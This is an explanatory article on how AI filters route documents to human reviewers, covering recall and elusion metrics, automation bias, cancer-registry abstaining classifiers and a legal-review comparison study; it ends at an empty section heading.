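# AI filtering of documents into exceptions for human review: how it works, what it misses and how reviewers' attention changes

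## What a document filter does and how its errors are measured

A document filter reads every record in a collection and selects the records, or passages within them, that a person will see. Law firms, auditors, hospitals, research teams and public agencies use filters when they have more text than their staff can read. The selected records or passages are called exceptions, or flagged items. The rest make up the unflagged set, which normally nobody reads. Older filters used keyword lists or classifiers trained on labelled examples. Many current ones use large language models, which can apply criteria written in ordinary prose. With any of these methods, users need to know whether the filter and reviewers together find more of what matters than people found before, and how to check this.

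Contract review is one example. The software company Snowflake sells its services through order forms whose terms vary by customer, and an unusual clause can change how the company must account for the revenue. Its internal auditors used to read these forms line by line and had time only for a sample. According to Snowflake (2026), an AI agent now reads all of them, thousands a quarter, and the auditors concentrate on the clauses it marks as nonstandard. The company says this has cut review time by 70%.

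### From file to decision

The software first turns each file into text, whether it arrives as a PDF, email, scan or photograph. Images need optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of writing into characters. OpenAI runs a similar contract agent for its own finance staff, and its inputs include phone photos of contracts with handwritten edits (OpenAI, 2025).

The system then classifies each document or extracts facts from it. Snowflake's agent pulls out the customer's name, the capacity purchased, the discounts, the payment schedule and dozens of other fields. For long contracts, OpenAI's agent retrieves the passages that look relevant and gives the model only those, so some of the text is filtered out before the model reads it.

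Scoring compares the result with a criterion. At Snowflake the criterion is a "playbook", a table of rules that the auditors write and edit. Each rule names a term, lists the signs for detecting it and classifies it as standard or nonstandard. Rules catch only what their writers foresaw, so Snowflake added a second detector. It stores known standard contract language in numerical form and flags any clause whose meaning is far from all of it as possibly new. Auditors label these clauses as real anomalies or noise.

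Many filters score each document, send those above a cut-off to human reviewers and set the rest aside. Others accept the system's answer without human review when its confidence score exceeds a threshold, and send reviewers the doubtful cases. In both designs, the threshold determines how much people read.

A person then decides what to do with the exceptions. At Snowflake, an auditor sees the clause, its page, a confidence score and an explanation, and can approve, override or escalate the finding. The system stores the corrections and uses them in later runs. Afterwards, a firm can choose to check the unflagged set, usually by having people read a random sample of it, though neither Snowflake nor OpenAI describes such a check.

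### The measures, on one example

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 matter. Its prevalence, the share of documents that matter, is 1%. A filter flags 5,000 documents, and 850 of these matter.

Recall is the share of relevant documents that the filter flagged, here 850 of 1,000, or 85%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, here 850 of 5,000, or 17%. A reviewer working through the queue therefore sees about five irrelevant documents for every relevant one, compared with 99 in the full collection. The elusion rate is the share of unflagged documents that are relevant, here 150 of 95,000, or about 0.16%.

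Reviewers then read the queue. If they recognise 80% of the relevant documents they see, they find 680 of the 850. End-to-end recall, the share of relevant documents found by the filter and reviewers together, is therefore 68%. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives the same answer, provided that the 80% describes how reviewers perform on the documents this filter passes to them and not on an easier set. Of the 320 relevant documents lost, the filter missed 150, and reviewers saw the other 170 but did not recognise them as relevant.

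Much of this vocabulary entered document work through litigation, where each side must hand over the documents that fit the other side's request. Lawyers look for these "responsive" documents with technology-assisted review (TAR), which uses a trained classifier. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn against quoting a tool's recall as if it were the recall of the whole effort. They cite litigation over Biomet hip implants, in which a US court concluded in 2013 that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". The search's estimated recall was about 60%, not counting reviewers' mistakes. Each extra step lowers recall further. In an example from *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021), a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, a classifier finds 80% of those, and reviewers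 recognise 75% of the relevant documents they see, so overall recall is 42%.

A small elusion rate is weak evidence of a good search, though litigants and vendors often present it as proof. The table below compares the filter above with two worse ones on the same 100,000 documents. Its last column gives accuracy, the share of all documents that a filter sorts correctly.

| Filter | Flagged | Of these, relevant | Recall | Precision | Elusion rate | Accuracy |
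|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5,000 | 850 | 85% | 17% | 0.16% | 95.7% |
| Narrow filter | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 40% | 0.61% | 98.8% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 1.00% | 99.0% |

The bottom row is Grossman and Cormack's own example of a review that finds no relevant documents but can still report 1% elusion and 99% accuracy. Accuracy ranks the three filters in exactly the wrong order. Elusion ranks them correctly, but it differs by less than a percentage point between a good filter and a useless one, because its denominator is all the unflagged documents, and nearly all of those are irrelevant whatever the filter does. When prevalence is 1%, a filter has to do worse than chance to push elusion above 1%.

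To get from elusion to recall one needs two counts as well:

recall = F / (F + e × U)

where F is the number of relevant documents found, e the elusion rate and U the size of the unflagged set. With F at 850, e at 0.16% and U at 95,000, recall is 85%. Keep the first two figures and let the unflagged set grow to ten million documents, and some 16,000 missed items stand against the 850 found. Recall is then about 5%, at the same elusion rate.

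In a real collection, the number of responsive documents, 1,000 in this example, is unknown, and people do not fully agree on which documents count. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams label the same documents, each team marks as responsive no more than about 70% of what the other marked. A team that carefully read everything would therefore reach only about 70% recall when measured against a second team's labels. Measured that way, an end-to-end recall of 68% is close to what a single team could achieve by reading every page, but it would be a much weaker result if measured against the reviewers' own decisions.

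### Wrong flags and missed items

When the filter wrongly flags an item, a reviewer sees that the clause is harmless and overrides the finding. This takes a few minutes and gives the system a correction to learn from. A missed item produces no correction, because it stays among documents that nobody opens and nothing distinguishes it from them. In the worked example, someone reading unflagged documents at random would have to read more than 600, on average, to find each missed item.

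Snowflake's corrections and labels come from what its agent surfaces, so they can teach the agent to stop flagging harmless clauses far more readily than to start flagging clauses it misses. This qualifies the claim that such systems improve with use. Auditors can still write a rule for a new kind of clause, which the agent then applies to the whole collection, but they must first learn of that kind of clause from somewhere else.

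In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) makes a parallel distinction for AI legal drafting, between errors present in a text, such as an invented citation, and omissions, such as a controlling precedent that the draft fails to mention. A lawyer can look up the citation, but to find the omission the lawyer must redo the work that the tool was supposed to do. A clinical note that leaves out something the patient said poses the same difficulty. Williams also notes that a document filter's omissions are easier to measure, because the collection is finite and reviewers can count the missed items if they read enough of it.

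People rarely do that reading, and checking only the flagged items can be badly misleading. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a language model mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the postings that were not remote, and most of its apparent mistakes turned out to be correct when the text was read. It would have passed a check of precision, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The model caught postings that mentioned remote work at the top of a short text and missed those that mentioned it once in a long one. Longer postings tend to advertise better-paid jobs, so the missed jobs paid roughly 8% more than comparable ones the model caught, and an estimate of the pay gap between remote and other jobs came out nearly 40% too low. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, so the 55% is weak evidence about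 stronger models. But misses in general tend to have something in common, and recall does not measure this because it counts every document equally. Grossman and Cormack make the same point about lawsuits, where most responsive documents resemble one another and a few unusual ones may matter most.

People also make this mistake without AI. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search for documents about a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant material. Across 51 topics, Grossman and Cormack recount, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. Because most of the documents they saw were relevant, the searchers assumed they had found most of the relevant ones. Any evaluation of a new filter should compare it with these results and with the earlier practice of Snowflake's auditors, who read only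 a sample of contracts.

### Where items drop out

A file can fail before any model judges it. A scan too faint for OCR yields empty or garbled text, and since empty text meets no criterion, the file goes unflagged unless the software treats empty text as a failure. A system that cuts long files to a fixed length loses everything after the cut. OCR can also produce readable text that gets the facts wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the example of 1,250.00 turning into 12,500.00, an error that a standard character error rate counts like any misspelling. Lonkar proposes that systems record "illegible", "absent" and "ambiguous" as separate states, so that a blank field isn't mistaken for confirmation that the document lacks the information. The proposal is theoretical and comes with no test data, but it would take little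 effort to adopt.

A badly worded criterion makes a filter miss every document of the same kind. For example, a filter that matches the phrase "termination for convenience" will miss a contract in which either party may "end this agreement at any time without giving a reason", though a language model may well catch it. Snowflake's detector for new clauses offers some protection against such misses. It would be less likely to catch a payment clause that allows 300 days instead of the company's usual 30, because the wording is close to the standard.

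Lowering the cut-off reduces the number of relevant documents the filter misses but increases the number of irrelevant ones it flags. Suppose that a lower cut-off in the worked example flags 12,000 documents, including 930 of the 1,000 relevant ones. Recall rises to 93%, precision drops below 8%, and reviewers have 7,000 more documents to read. If they still recognise 80% of the relevant documents they see, they find 744, a gain of 64. If the longer queue and smaller share of relevant documents tire them and they recognise only 73%, they find 679, one fewer than before. For this reason, Lonkar treats reviewers' capacity as one of the constraints on where to set the cut-off.

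Review is the last stage at which relevant documents can be lost, and the loss is often large. In the older litigation experiments that Grossman and Cormack cite, human reviewers' recall ranged from 25% to 80%, with an average of 59%. Using that average instead of the 80% in the worked example lowers end-to-end recall to about 50%. Some of this shortfall comes from disagreement about relevance, and some from inattention. Lonkar proposes counting how often reviewers correct a machine error, accept one, make a correct output wrong, or escalate an unclear case. All four counts cover only outputs that reviewers see, so even a complete log would omit the 150 documents that the filter never sent.

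### Automation bias

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a system's output and overlook problems it does not flag. The idea emerged from aviation research in the 1990s, as cockpits became more automated. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and, in *Automation Bias* (1998), described the bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it or despite conflicting evidence. It can also lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to detect it.

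The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error in an experiment from that period, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA from about 1998. She had 80 students perform simulated flight tasks, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for those without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. But across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly an average of 88.67 times, against 83.68 for the others. In a second experiment, Skitka warned some participants about both kinds of error, and they made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors.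 Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error.

For a document filter, omission errors are the more serious kind. They can occur even inside a flagged document, when a reviewer checks the highlighted clause and passes over the one below. They are also harder to study. The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, could count only commission errors because respondents had no chance to correct anything before the system gave its advice. In an annotation experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Correcting a filter's miss takes far more work than that because the reviewer must first find it.

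A recent trial with clinicians suggests that even a message saying an AI has withheld its prediction influences people. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each of whom might need any combination of three treatments. On the diagnoses that the AI got wrong, showing its predictions cut treatment accuracy from 62% to 50%. For another group, the system withheld those predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. Accuracy was then 55%, but these clinicians left out 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They had all ticked a box beforehand to confirm that a withheld prediction carried no opinion. The rise in omitted treatments was 13 percentage points among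 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and 2 among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference formally.

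## Cancer pathology reports: coding the sure cases and sending people the rest

In many US cancer registries, a model codes the pathology reports on which its confidence is high, and people code the rest. These registries belong to the Surveillance, Epidemiology and End Results program (SEER) of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), which covers about 48% of the US population. SEER records more than 850,000 new cases a year, according to Hanson (2024) in *AI in Medicine*. Nearly all cancers are diagnosed by examining tissue under a microscope, so the registries' main source is the pathologist's report, which is written in prose. Registrars have traditionally read these reports by hand, which is one reason national figures come out about two years late. Since 2021 they have used MOSSAIC, a set of models that NCI developed with the US Department of Energy. Hanson works at the department's Oak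 Ridge National Laboratory.

### What a registrar extracts

A registrar enters five codes: the organ in which the cancer began (70 categories by Hanson's count), the part of that organ (324), the cell type, or histology (626), the side of the body (7), and the tumour's behaviour, such as benign or malignant (4). This information can be hard to find in a report. One sample in Hanson's talk describes three specimens, many measurements and the state of the lymph nodes before giving the diagnosis, a duct carcinoma of the left breast.

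Two models process a report before any registrar sees it. A reportability model decides whether the report concerns a cancer that the registry must count. Reports that it rejects update the patient's follow-up record and leave the workflow, and some registries then delete them. An extraction model tries to code the others. NCI's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter of the registry software's manual, gives the routing rules:

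- If the model's flag for the whole report is positive, the software enters the codes without a registrar.
- If that flag is negative but the flags for organ, histology, behaviour and side are all positive, the software still codes most of the reports and sends registrars a random sample as a quality check. A diagram from NCI (2023) puts the sample at 10%.
- If any of those four flags is negative, a registrar codes the report.

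According to the manual, the quality check leaves out the reports with the highest confidence. For those reports, NCI requires accuracy above 97% on each field and also on all fields combined. The second condition is much stricter than the first if it means that every code must be right on more than 97% of reports. Five fields that were each 97% accurate, with independent errors, would all be right on only 86% of reports.

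Hanson's September 2024 talk gives two figures for the share of reports coded automatically, about 32% on one slide and 23–27% on another, both at more than 98% accuracy. Registrars were therefore still coding at least two-thirds of the reports. NCI had hoped to reach 50% automatic coding by the end of that year, but its 2025 manual gives no newer figure. Histology is a large part of the difficulty. The production model's F1 score on histology, which combines precision and recall, is 0.79 when every report counts equally but 0.33 when every category does, because the model does badly on the many rare categories.

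### How a model learns to decline

The classifier gives each possible code a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The simplest way to make it abstain is to accept the top code only if its probability passes a cut-off. Hanson shows the effect on another MOSSAIC model, which sorts reports into metastasis, no metastasis and unknown. With a cut-off of 0.955, the model declined 27% of reports. On the reports it kept, average precision rose from 0.86 to 0.95 and average recall from 0.89 to 0.97. But the recall figure excludes the declined reports, which included 48% of the reports that described a metastasis and 18% of those that did not. The registry depends on human reviewers to find the metastases in the declined reports.

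The extraction model uses a design that learns to decline during training, the deep abstaining classifier. It has an extra output for "no answer", and training minimises this loss on each report:

loss = (1 − a) × H + α × ln(1 / (1 − a))

Here a is the probability that the model assigns to "no answer". H is the ordinary training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right code after the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. α sets the penalty for declining to answer. Shifting probability to "no answer" shrinks the first term and increases the second. The value of a that minimizes the loss is zero when H is below α, and 1 − α/H when H is above α.

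Suppose α is 0.5. If the model gives the right code a probability of 90%, H is 0.11 and training favours answering. If it gives the right code only 20%, H is 1.61 and training pushes the abstention probability, a, towards 69%. Raising α to 1 lowers that to 38%. In use, the model doesn't have the right code, so it declines when a text resembles those that produced large losses in training.

Developers adjust the penalty or the cut-off until the accepted reports reach a target accuracy. *Why I'm not Answering* (2020) describes a classifier with a target accuracy above 95% on six tasks. It cut the error rate by a factor of two to five by abstaining on 25–45% of reports. Many of its mistakes in identifying the organ came from reports that discussed metastases, lymph nodes or several cancer sites. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) set the target at 97% for each task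 and traced mismatches to overlapping categories, wrong labels in the training data, and reports with conflicting or missing information.

### Moving the threshold

Coverage is the share of reports that the system accepts without a person. Selective error is the share of those accepted reports that it gets wrong. For a confidence score c and a cut-off t:

coverage(t) = reports with c ≥ t ÷ all reports

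selective error(t) = wrong reports with c ≥ t ÷ reports with c ≥ t

The table shows an invented batch of 10,000 reports.

| Cut-off | Accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Selective error | Sent to registrars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2,500 | 25% | 25 | 1.0% | 7,500 |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 40% | 85 | 2.1% | 6,000 |
| 0.85 | 6,000 | 60% | 285 | 4.8% | 4,000 |
| None | 10,000 | 100% | 1,685 | 16.9% | 0 |

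Plotting selective error against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, and each row is one point on it. If the registry requires 97% accuracy, it can use a cut-off of 0.95 but not 0.85. It could also choose a cut-off in between. One in ten reports scoring from 0.85 to 0.95 is wrong, but the registry could accept 500 of them and still average 3% error. Wrong codes would rise from 85 to 135. The accepted set can therefore meet its accuracy target while its lowest-scoring reports have a much higher error rate, because the easy reports bring the average down.

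In a 2024 presentation, NCI reported that the metastasis model was 90% accurate on 5,389 test reports. When it declined 9% of them, it was 94% accurate on the rest. By these rounded figures, the model was wrong on about half of the reports it declined, so it was declining reports it was more likely to get wrong. But more than half of its errors were still among the reports it accepted.

Lonkar's framework for financial documents has a rule for the single item. Let q be the probability that a value is correct, L the cost of an error, c here the cost of a review, and r the chance that the value is still wrong after review. Review costs less on average when

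q < 1 − r − c/L

If reviewers leave 3% of values wrong and an error costs 20 times as much as a review, people should review any value with model confidence below 92%. If an error costs 200 times as much, the threshold rises to 96.5%. If an error costs 20 times as much but reviewers leave 10% of values wrong, the threshold falls to 85%. To apply this rule, a registry would need to know how often its registrars make mistakes on the reports the model doesn't code, and NCI's manual doesn't include that figure.

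### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers, so that 90% of reports with a score of 0.9 are coded correctly. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, group predictions into bands by score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

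A threshold can work without calibration if likelier answers get higher scores and there is a labelled sample on which to measure the error above the cut-off. For reports that the model could not code, registrars see up to three scored suggestions per field, and NCI's manual warns that the scores only rank the suggestions and that all of them may be wrong. Lonkar's rule is stricter because it requires q to be a true probability.

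A score can also be calibrated on average but not for a particular group of reports. Suppose 1,000 reports score 0.98 and 980 of them are coded correctly. If 950 concern common cancers, with 5 errors, and 50 concern rare ones, with 15 errors, the score is calibrated overall, but 30% of the rare cancers have the wrong code. All 1,000 reports would meet a 97% rule, so none would go to a registrar.

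### Confident errors and changed formats

Mistakes by the reportability model matter more than miscoding because a rejected report leaves the workflow. Kentucky's registry has published evidence on the model, which developers trained on 3.8 million reports from Seattle. To check whether it would become outdated, they also trained a version on reports from 2015–2020 and tested it on reports from 2021 and 2022. Accuracy was 99.65%, compared with 99.78% on a random split, and NCI concluded that there was no drift over time.

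That test kept the location the same, but Hands, Huang and colleagues (*In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, 2026) tested the Seattle model on 418,166 reports from Kentucky and compared it with a model they had trained on other Kentucky reports. The Seattle model wrongly flagged 18.3% of the non-reportable reports and missed 1.0% of the reportable ones, compared with 9.7% and 0.3% for the Kentucky model.

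The choice of model depended on how much reading the registry would tolerate. Hands and colleagues trained three versions with different weights on the two kinds of report, and took the one with the fewest misses among those that wrongly flagged under 10%. The next version would have missed 0.2% instead of 0.3%, which on their test set means perhaps 170 fewer misses but about 8,300 more irrelevant reports to read.

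The misses were concentrated in rare cancers. The local model missed 0.01% of breast reports and 0.05% of lung reports, but its miss rates were highest for sites such as the tongue, mouth and gum. The researchers read 30 of its 478 apparent misses and found nothing reportable in 26, which suggests that the labels were often wrong and that the true miss rate is below 0.3%. The other four were all unusual cases, including a rare head and neck cancer and a benign brain condition. This is consistent with the rates by site, though the sample is small.

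Hands and colleagues' test set also included a large group of reports that the Seattle model had earlier rejected. When they reran the same model on the same messages, it flagged 1.8% of them as reportable, because software updates and changes in the data from laboratories had altered the text that the parser extracted. An abstaining model offers little protection against this, because it can be as confident about garbled text as about clean text. Lonkar would treat any change to preprocessing as a new version of the whole system that needs fresh tests. He also wants separate test sets for later periods and for unseen institutions. A test set from unseen institutions would have exposed the Seattle model's problem in Kentucky.

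### Audits of what the models set aside

The Kentucky researchers drew 600 reports at random, half labeled reportable and half not. Two specialists classified each one independently, and a third settled disagreements. The specialists reclassified 62 of the 300 "reportable" reports as non-reportable. A single registrar had assigned most of the original labels quickly, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. The local model, trained on labels of this kind, also classified 61 of those 62 as reportable.

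The other half of the sample included 243 reports that the Seattle model had rejected and no person had read. The specialists found nothing reportable in any of them. This amounts to a check of the unflagged set, and the result is reassuring, though 243 is a small number. With n independent items and no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for 243 reports is 1.2%. The test set held roughly 209,000 rejected reports, so the audit is consistent with anything from none to about 2,500 reportable cases among them. Lonkar calculates that ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 2,995 items without an error, and more if the items resemble one another, as reports from one laboratory do.

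Georgia's registry checked a different filter, free software from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the minutes of NCI's *Users Group Teleconference* (May 2024), the filter rejected 17,124 of 201,597 reports from 2021. Registrars had classed 571 of the rejected reports as reportable, but a manual review found that only 123 were, or 0.7% of those rejected (the elusion rate). All of the reports had already passed through an earlier commercial filter, so the check could not find reportable cases which that filter had missed. Georgia planned to look for those next, at one hospital.

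The automatic codes have had less public scrutiny. NCI could audit them using the random sample in the routing rules, but the manual includes no results from it. Registries probably catch some wrong codes later, because they combine about 3.6 records into each case and a miscoded report may conflict with the hospital's summary. A case that the reportability model rejects can also still reach the registry through the hospital, so a missed report matters less there than it would in a lawsuit or an audit.

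### A limit for each field

The registry rules apply the same accuracy standard to every field in a report. Lonkar sets a separate error limit for each type of critical field, such as an amount, a minus sign, a currency or an account number, depending on what an error would cost. The system may work without review only if the upper confidence bound on the error rate for every critical field, not just the observed rate, stays within that field's limit. A high average across fields can't make up for failure on one of them. If systems were ranked by their average over five equally weighted fields, one that got four fields perfect and the currency always wrong would score 80% and outrank one that got every field right 75% of the time. A registry using this approach might require higher accuracy for histology than for the side of the body, or set stricter limits for rare cancers.

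For each value that goes to review, Lonkar wants the reviewer to see:

- the value and the exact text as printed
- the place on the page, with the table row or column
- any rule that converted the text into the value
- the confidence score and the results of arithmetic checks

In his example, a bank statement shows a payroll payment in parentheses, meaning money out, and the system reads it as money in. The digits are right and the confidence may be high, but the running balance no longer adds up, so the software sends the item to a person. This kind of check can catch an error the model made with high confidence because it does not use the model's confidence. The registrar's screen shows the full report with keywords highlighted. The manual does not describe a link from each suggested code to the passage it is based on.

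Registry software holds both the model's predictions and the registrar's final codes, so a registry could already count how often registrars change a prediction. That gives part of the information needed for Lonkar's four counts (errors corrected, errors accepted, correct values changed, unclear cases escalated). To find out whether a change was right, or whether an accepted suggestion was wrong, someone has to read a sample afresh, as the Kentucky specialists did.

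### What is left for the registrars

Coding the high-confidence reports automatically changes the mix left for people. If Hanson's abstention rates for the metastasis model held across the 60,471 reports labelled for that task, metastases would make up about 44% of the reports sent to people, up from 25% of all reports, and "unknown" reports would make up 9%, up from 4%. The higher share of metastases may help reviewers, who tend to overlook what they seldom see, but each report is likely to take longer than average to code. NCI's estimate that automatic coding saves 14,000 hours a year may be too high if it assumes that the easy reports took as long to code as the average one.

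Registrars do have an advantage on hard reports. *CAT*, an earlier proposal for triaging SEER reports, notes that experts draw on information beyond the report, which the model may lack. Some of what the model declines therefore can't be coded from the text alone, and a registrar has to look elsewhere. But the screen may discourage registrars from correcting the model's suggestions. They can accept a suggestion with one click but must look up or type any other code, and similar extra work discouraged corrections in the annotation experiment with 2,784 people.

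The queue has also been growing, which the minutes of NCI's *Users Group Teleconference* (April 2025) attribute to new registries, new laboratory feeds and reports that arrive unfiltered. Between 10% and 20% of manual tasks had two or more reports on the same specimen, and the software now groups these on one screen. Managers can also search the queue for phrases and mark a whole batch as non-reportable, which in effect adds another filter. NCI's manual advises caution with this feature.

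At the April 2025 meeting, NCI asked interested registries to write down how they process reports and estimate how long it takes, so that they could compare the times once the new screens were running. Neither the minutes nor the manual describes a test of whether removing the easy reports changes how accurately registrars code the rest, or of how new registrars learn the work without them. Managers can use the model's predictions to pick out training reports for one type of cancer at a time, but only from the reports that the model could not code.

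## The Mallinckrodt papers: a generative model against a managed review team

Researchers have been measuring how much lawyers' document searches miss for about forty years. In Blair and Maron's 1985 experiment, people searching with keyword queries found far less than they believed. Having people read everything instead became impractical as collections grew. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* that one person reading 300 documents a day would need nine years to read a million. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack compared exhaustive reading with technology-assisted review, in which people code a small fraction of the collection and a classifier sorts the rest. They found that technology-assisted review could achieve higher recall and precision than manual reading with less effort. A US federal court approved the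 method the following year.

That left open which documents people should code to train the classifier. Cormack and Grossman's *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014) compared three ways of choosing them on eight review tasks: selecting documents without the classifier, selecting those it was least certain about, and selecting those it rated most likely to be responsive. The third method, continuous active learning, did best on both recall and reading effort. Two practitioners in PLC Magazine (2026) call it almost routine in large English cases. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP tested a large language model against continuous active learning.

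### Examples and instructions

In active learning the software learns from reviewers' decisions as they make them. Douglas Forrest, an analyst who advises plaintiffs on document disputes, describes the process in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by an association of e-discovery specialists. With the seed documents that O'Halloran and colleagues describe, it runs as follows:

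1. Lawyers pick a few seed documents, some responsive and some not, and the software trains a classifier on them.
2. The classifier scores every document, and the software puts the highest-scoring unread ones in the reviewers' queue.
3. Reviewers code each document as responsive or not responsive.
4. The software retrains on these codes, rescores the collection and refills the queue.
5. When the queue yields few responsive documents, the team stops and checks the result.

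At the end, reviewers have coded some documents in the collection responsive and others not responsive, and nobody has opened the rest. A person has read everything that the party hands over, except items attached to a responsive document. Each code determines what happens to that document and changes which documents reviewers see next.

Prompt-based review replaces the examples with written instructions. Robert Keeling and other Redgrave lawyers set out the steps in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), using aiR for Review, a tool from the software company Relativity. The lawyers fill in a template with an overview of the matter, the people and their aliases, the organisations, any special terms and the criteria for responsiveness, much as a protocol for human reviewers would. The language model reads the text of each document and returns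 a score from 0 (junk) through 2 (borderline) to 4 (highly relevant), with a short rationale and citations to the passages behind it. The lawyers test the prompt on a small sample, compare the results with human decisions, rewrite the prompt and repeat until they are satisfied. They then run it on the whole collection.

The model judges every document by the same instructions, so the order of reading doesn't matter and one reviewer's mistake can't spread to other documents. But a fault in the prompt affects the entire collection.

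### The Redgrave study

Mallinckrodt was a leading maker of generic opioids and is one of the companies implicated in the US overdose crisis. In 2022 the University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University added 1.4 million of its documents to the public Opioid Industry Documents Archive, according to Kurtzman (2022), in *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker*. The archive's *Mallinckrodt Litigation Documents* page says they include emails between sales representatives and doctors, sales training materials, pay plans for sales staff and submissions to regulators.

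Keeling, Ray Mangum, Eli Nelson and Kevin Reiss used 45,004 of these documents in *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a Redgrave working paper of June 2026. To be responsive, a document had to contain evidence of compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioids, sales or promotion was not enough. Two workflows applied this test to the same documents. In one, a lawyer prompted aiR for Review. In the other, 24 contract reviewers worked through a queue built by Relativity's active-learning software. A subject-matter expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either workflow's decisions, and the researchers scored both workflows against his decisions. They counted close calls against the AI, according to Neil Cameron, a legal technology analyst, in *Gen AI TAR*.

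All the firms involved have a commercial interest in this kind of review. Relativity makes both tools, and its download page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, calls the study independent and leads with the saving in hours. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes how the company hosted the data and ran the active-learning review under Redgrave's supervision, with reviewers who did not know they were in a study. In their public summaries, Keeling, Cimplifi and Relativity do not say who paid for the study. eDiscovery Today's *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* (2026), which reported the results to the trade, discloses that Relativity sponsors the site. The possible bias favours Relativity's newer product, although the company also sells the one that lost.

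The first four rows below come from Keeling's *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's blog. The other rows are calculated from those percentages and the 73 sample documents the expert coded responsive, so they are approximate.

| | aiR for Review | Active learning, 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |
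| Responsive documents found, of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Flagged per 1,000 documents | 221 | 120 |
| Flagged in the whole collection | 9,900 | 5,400 |
| Missed in the whole collection | 400 | 1,170 |

The AI found more responsive documents partly because it flagged more documents overall. Per 1,000 documents, it flagged about 100 more than the human team, and 17 more of the responsive ones. If the team had flagged another 100 at random from the documents it set aside, it would have found about 3 more responsive ones. The team still had a slightly higher F1 score, at 0.48 against 0.44, because each extra responsive document the AI found came with about five irrelevant ones. Keeling argues that this trade-off is often worthwhile in high-stakes matters, which is reasonable when a single document can change a case.

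The 18 hours cannot include reading the 9,900 documents the AI flagged, because that would have meant reading 550 an hour. If the firm wants a person to see each flagged document before it goes to the other side, one reviewer reading 300 a day would need 33 working days, or roughly 260 hours. Together with the original 18 hours, that would still be about a quarter of the team's 1,123 hours.

The two recall figures also measure different things. The 64% is end-to-end recall, covering software and readers together, while the 88% is the filter's recall before anyone reads its output. If reviewers then recognised 73% of the responsive documents among those flagged, end-to-end recall would drop to the team's 64%. Reviewers in the older litigation experiments averaged only 59%. They might do better with the AI's citations in front of them, but Redgrave did not measure that. A party can keep the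 full 88% by handing over everything flagged without human review, but then about seven in ten of the documents it discloses are ones the other side had no right to see.

### How much 73 documents can show

The sample of 1,000 sounds large, but recall depends only on the 73 responsive documents in it. For an observed recall r measured on n responsive documents, the 95% margin of error is roughly

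1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

This gives 88% plus or minus 7.5 points for the AI, or about 80% to 95%, and 64% plus or minus 11 points for the team, or about 53% to 75%. The two ranges come close but do not overlap.

Comparing two separate ranges understates the evidence here, because both workflows covered the same 73 documents. The better comparison is how often one found a document that the other missed. The AI missed 9 documents and the team missed 26. In the case least favourable to the AI, none of those misses overlap, and the 23-point gap would have a margin of about 15 points, which would put the true gap between 8 and 38 points. Any overlap would narrow that range. Cameron, who is otherwise critical, accepts that the difference is real.

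This comparison is between one prompt and one team on one set of documents, judged by one expert. Grossman and Cormack found that competent teams mark no more than about 70% of what another team marked, so the team's 64% looks fairly ordinary. The AI's 88% is unusually close agreement with another reader, although marking documents liberally helped. The archive has been public since 2022, so the model may have been trained on some of these documents. It is very unlikely to have been trained on the answers, because the lawyers devised the test for the study.

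### A second result from the same firm

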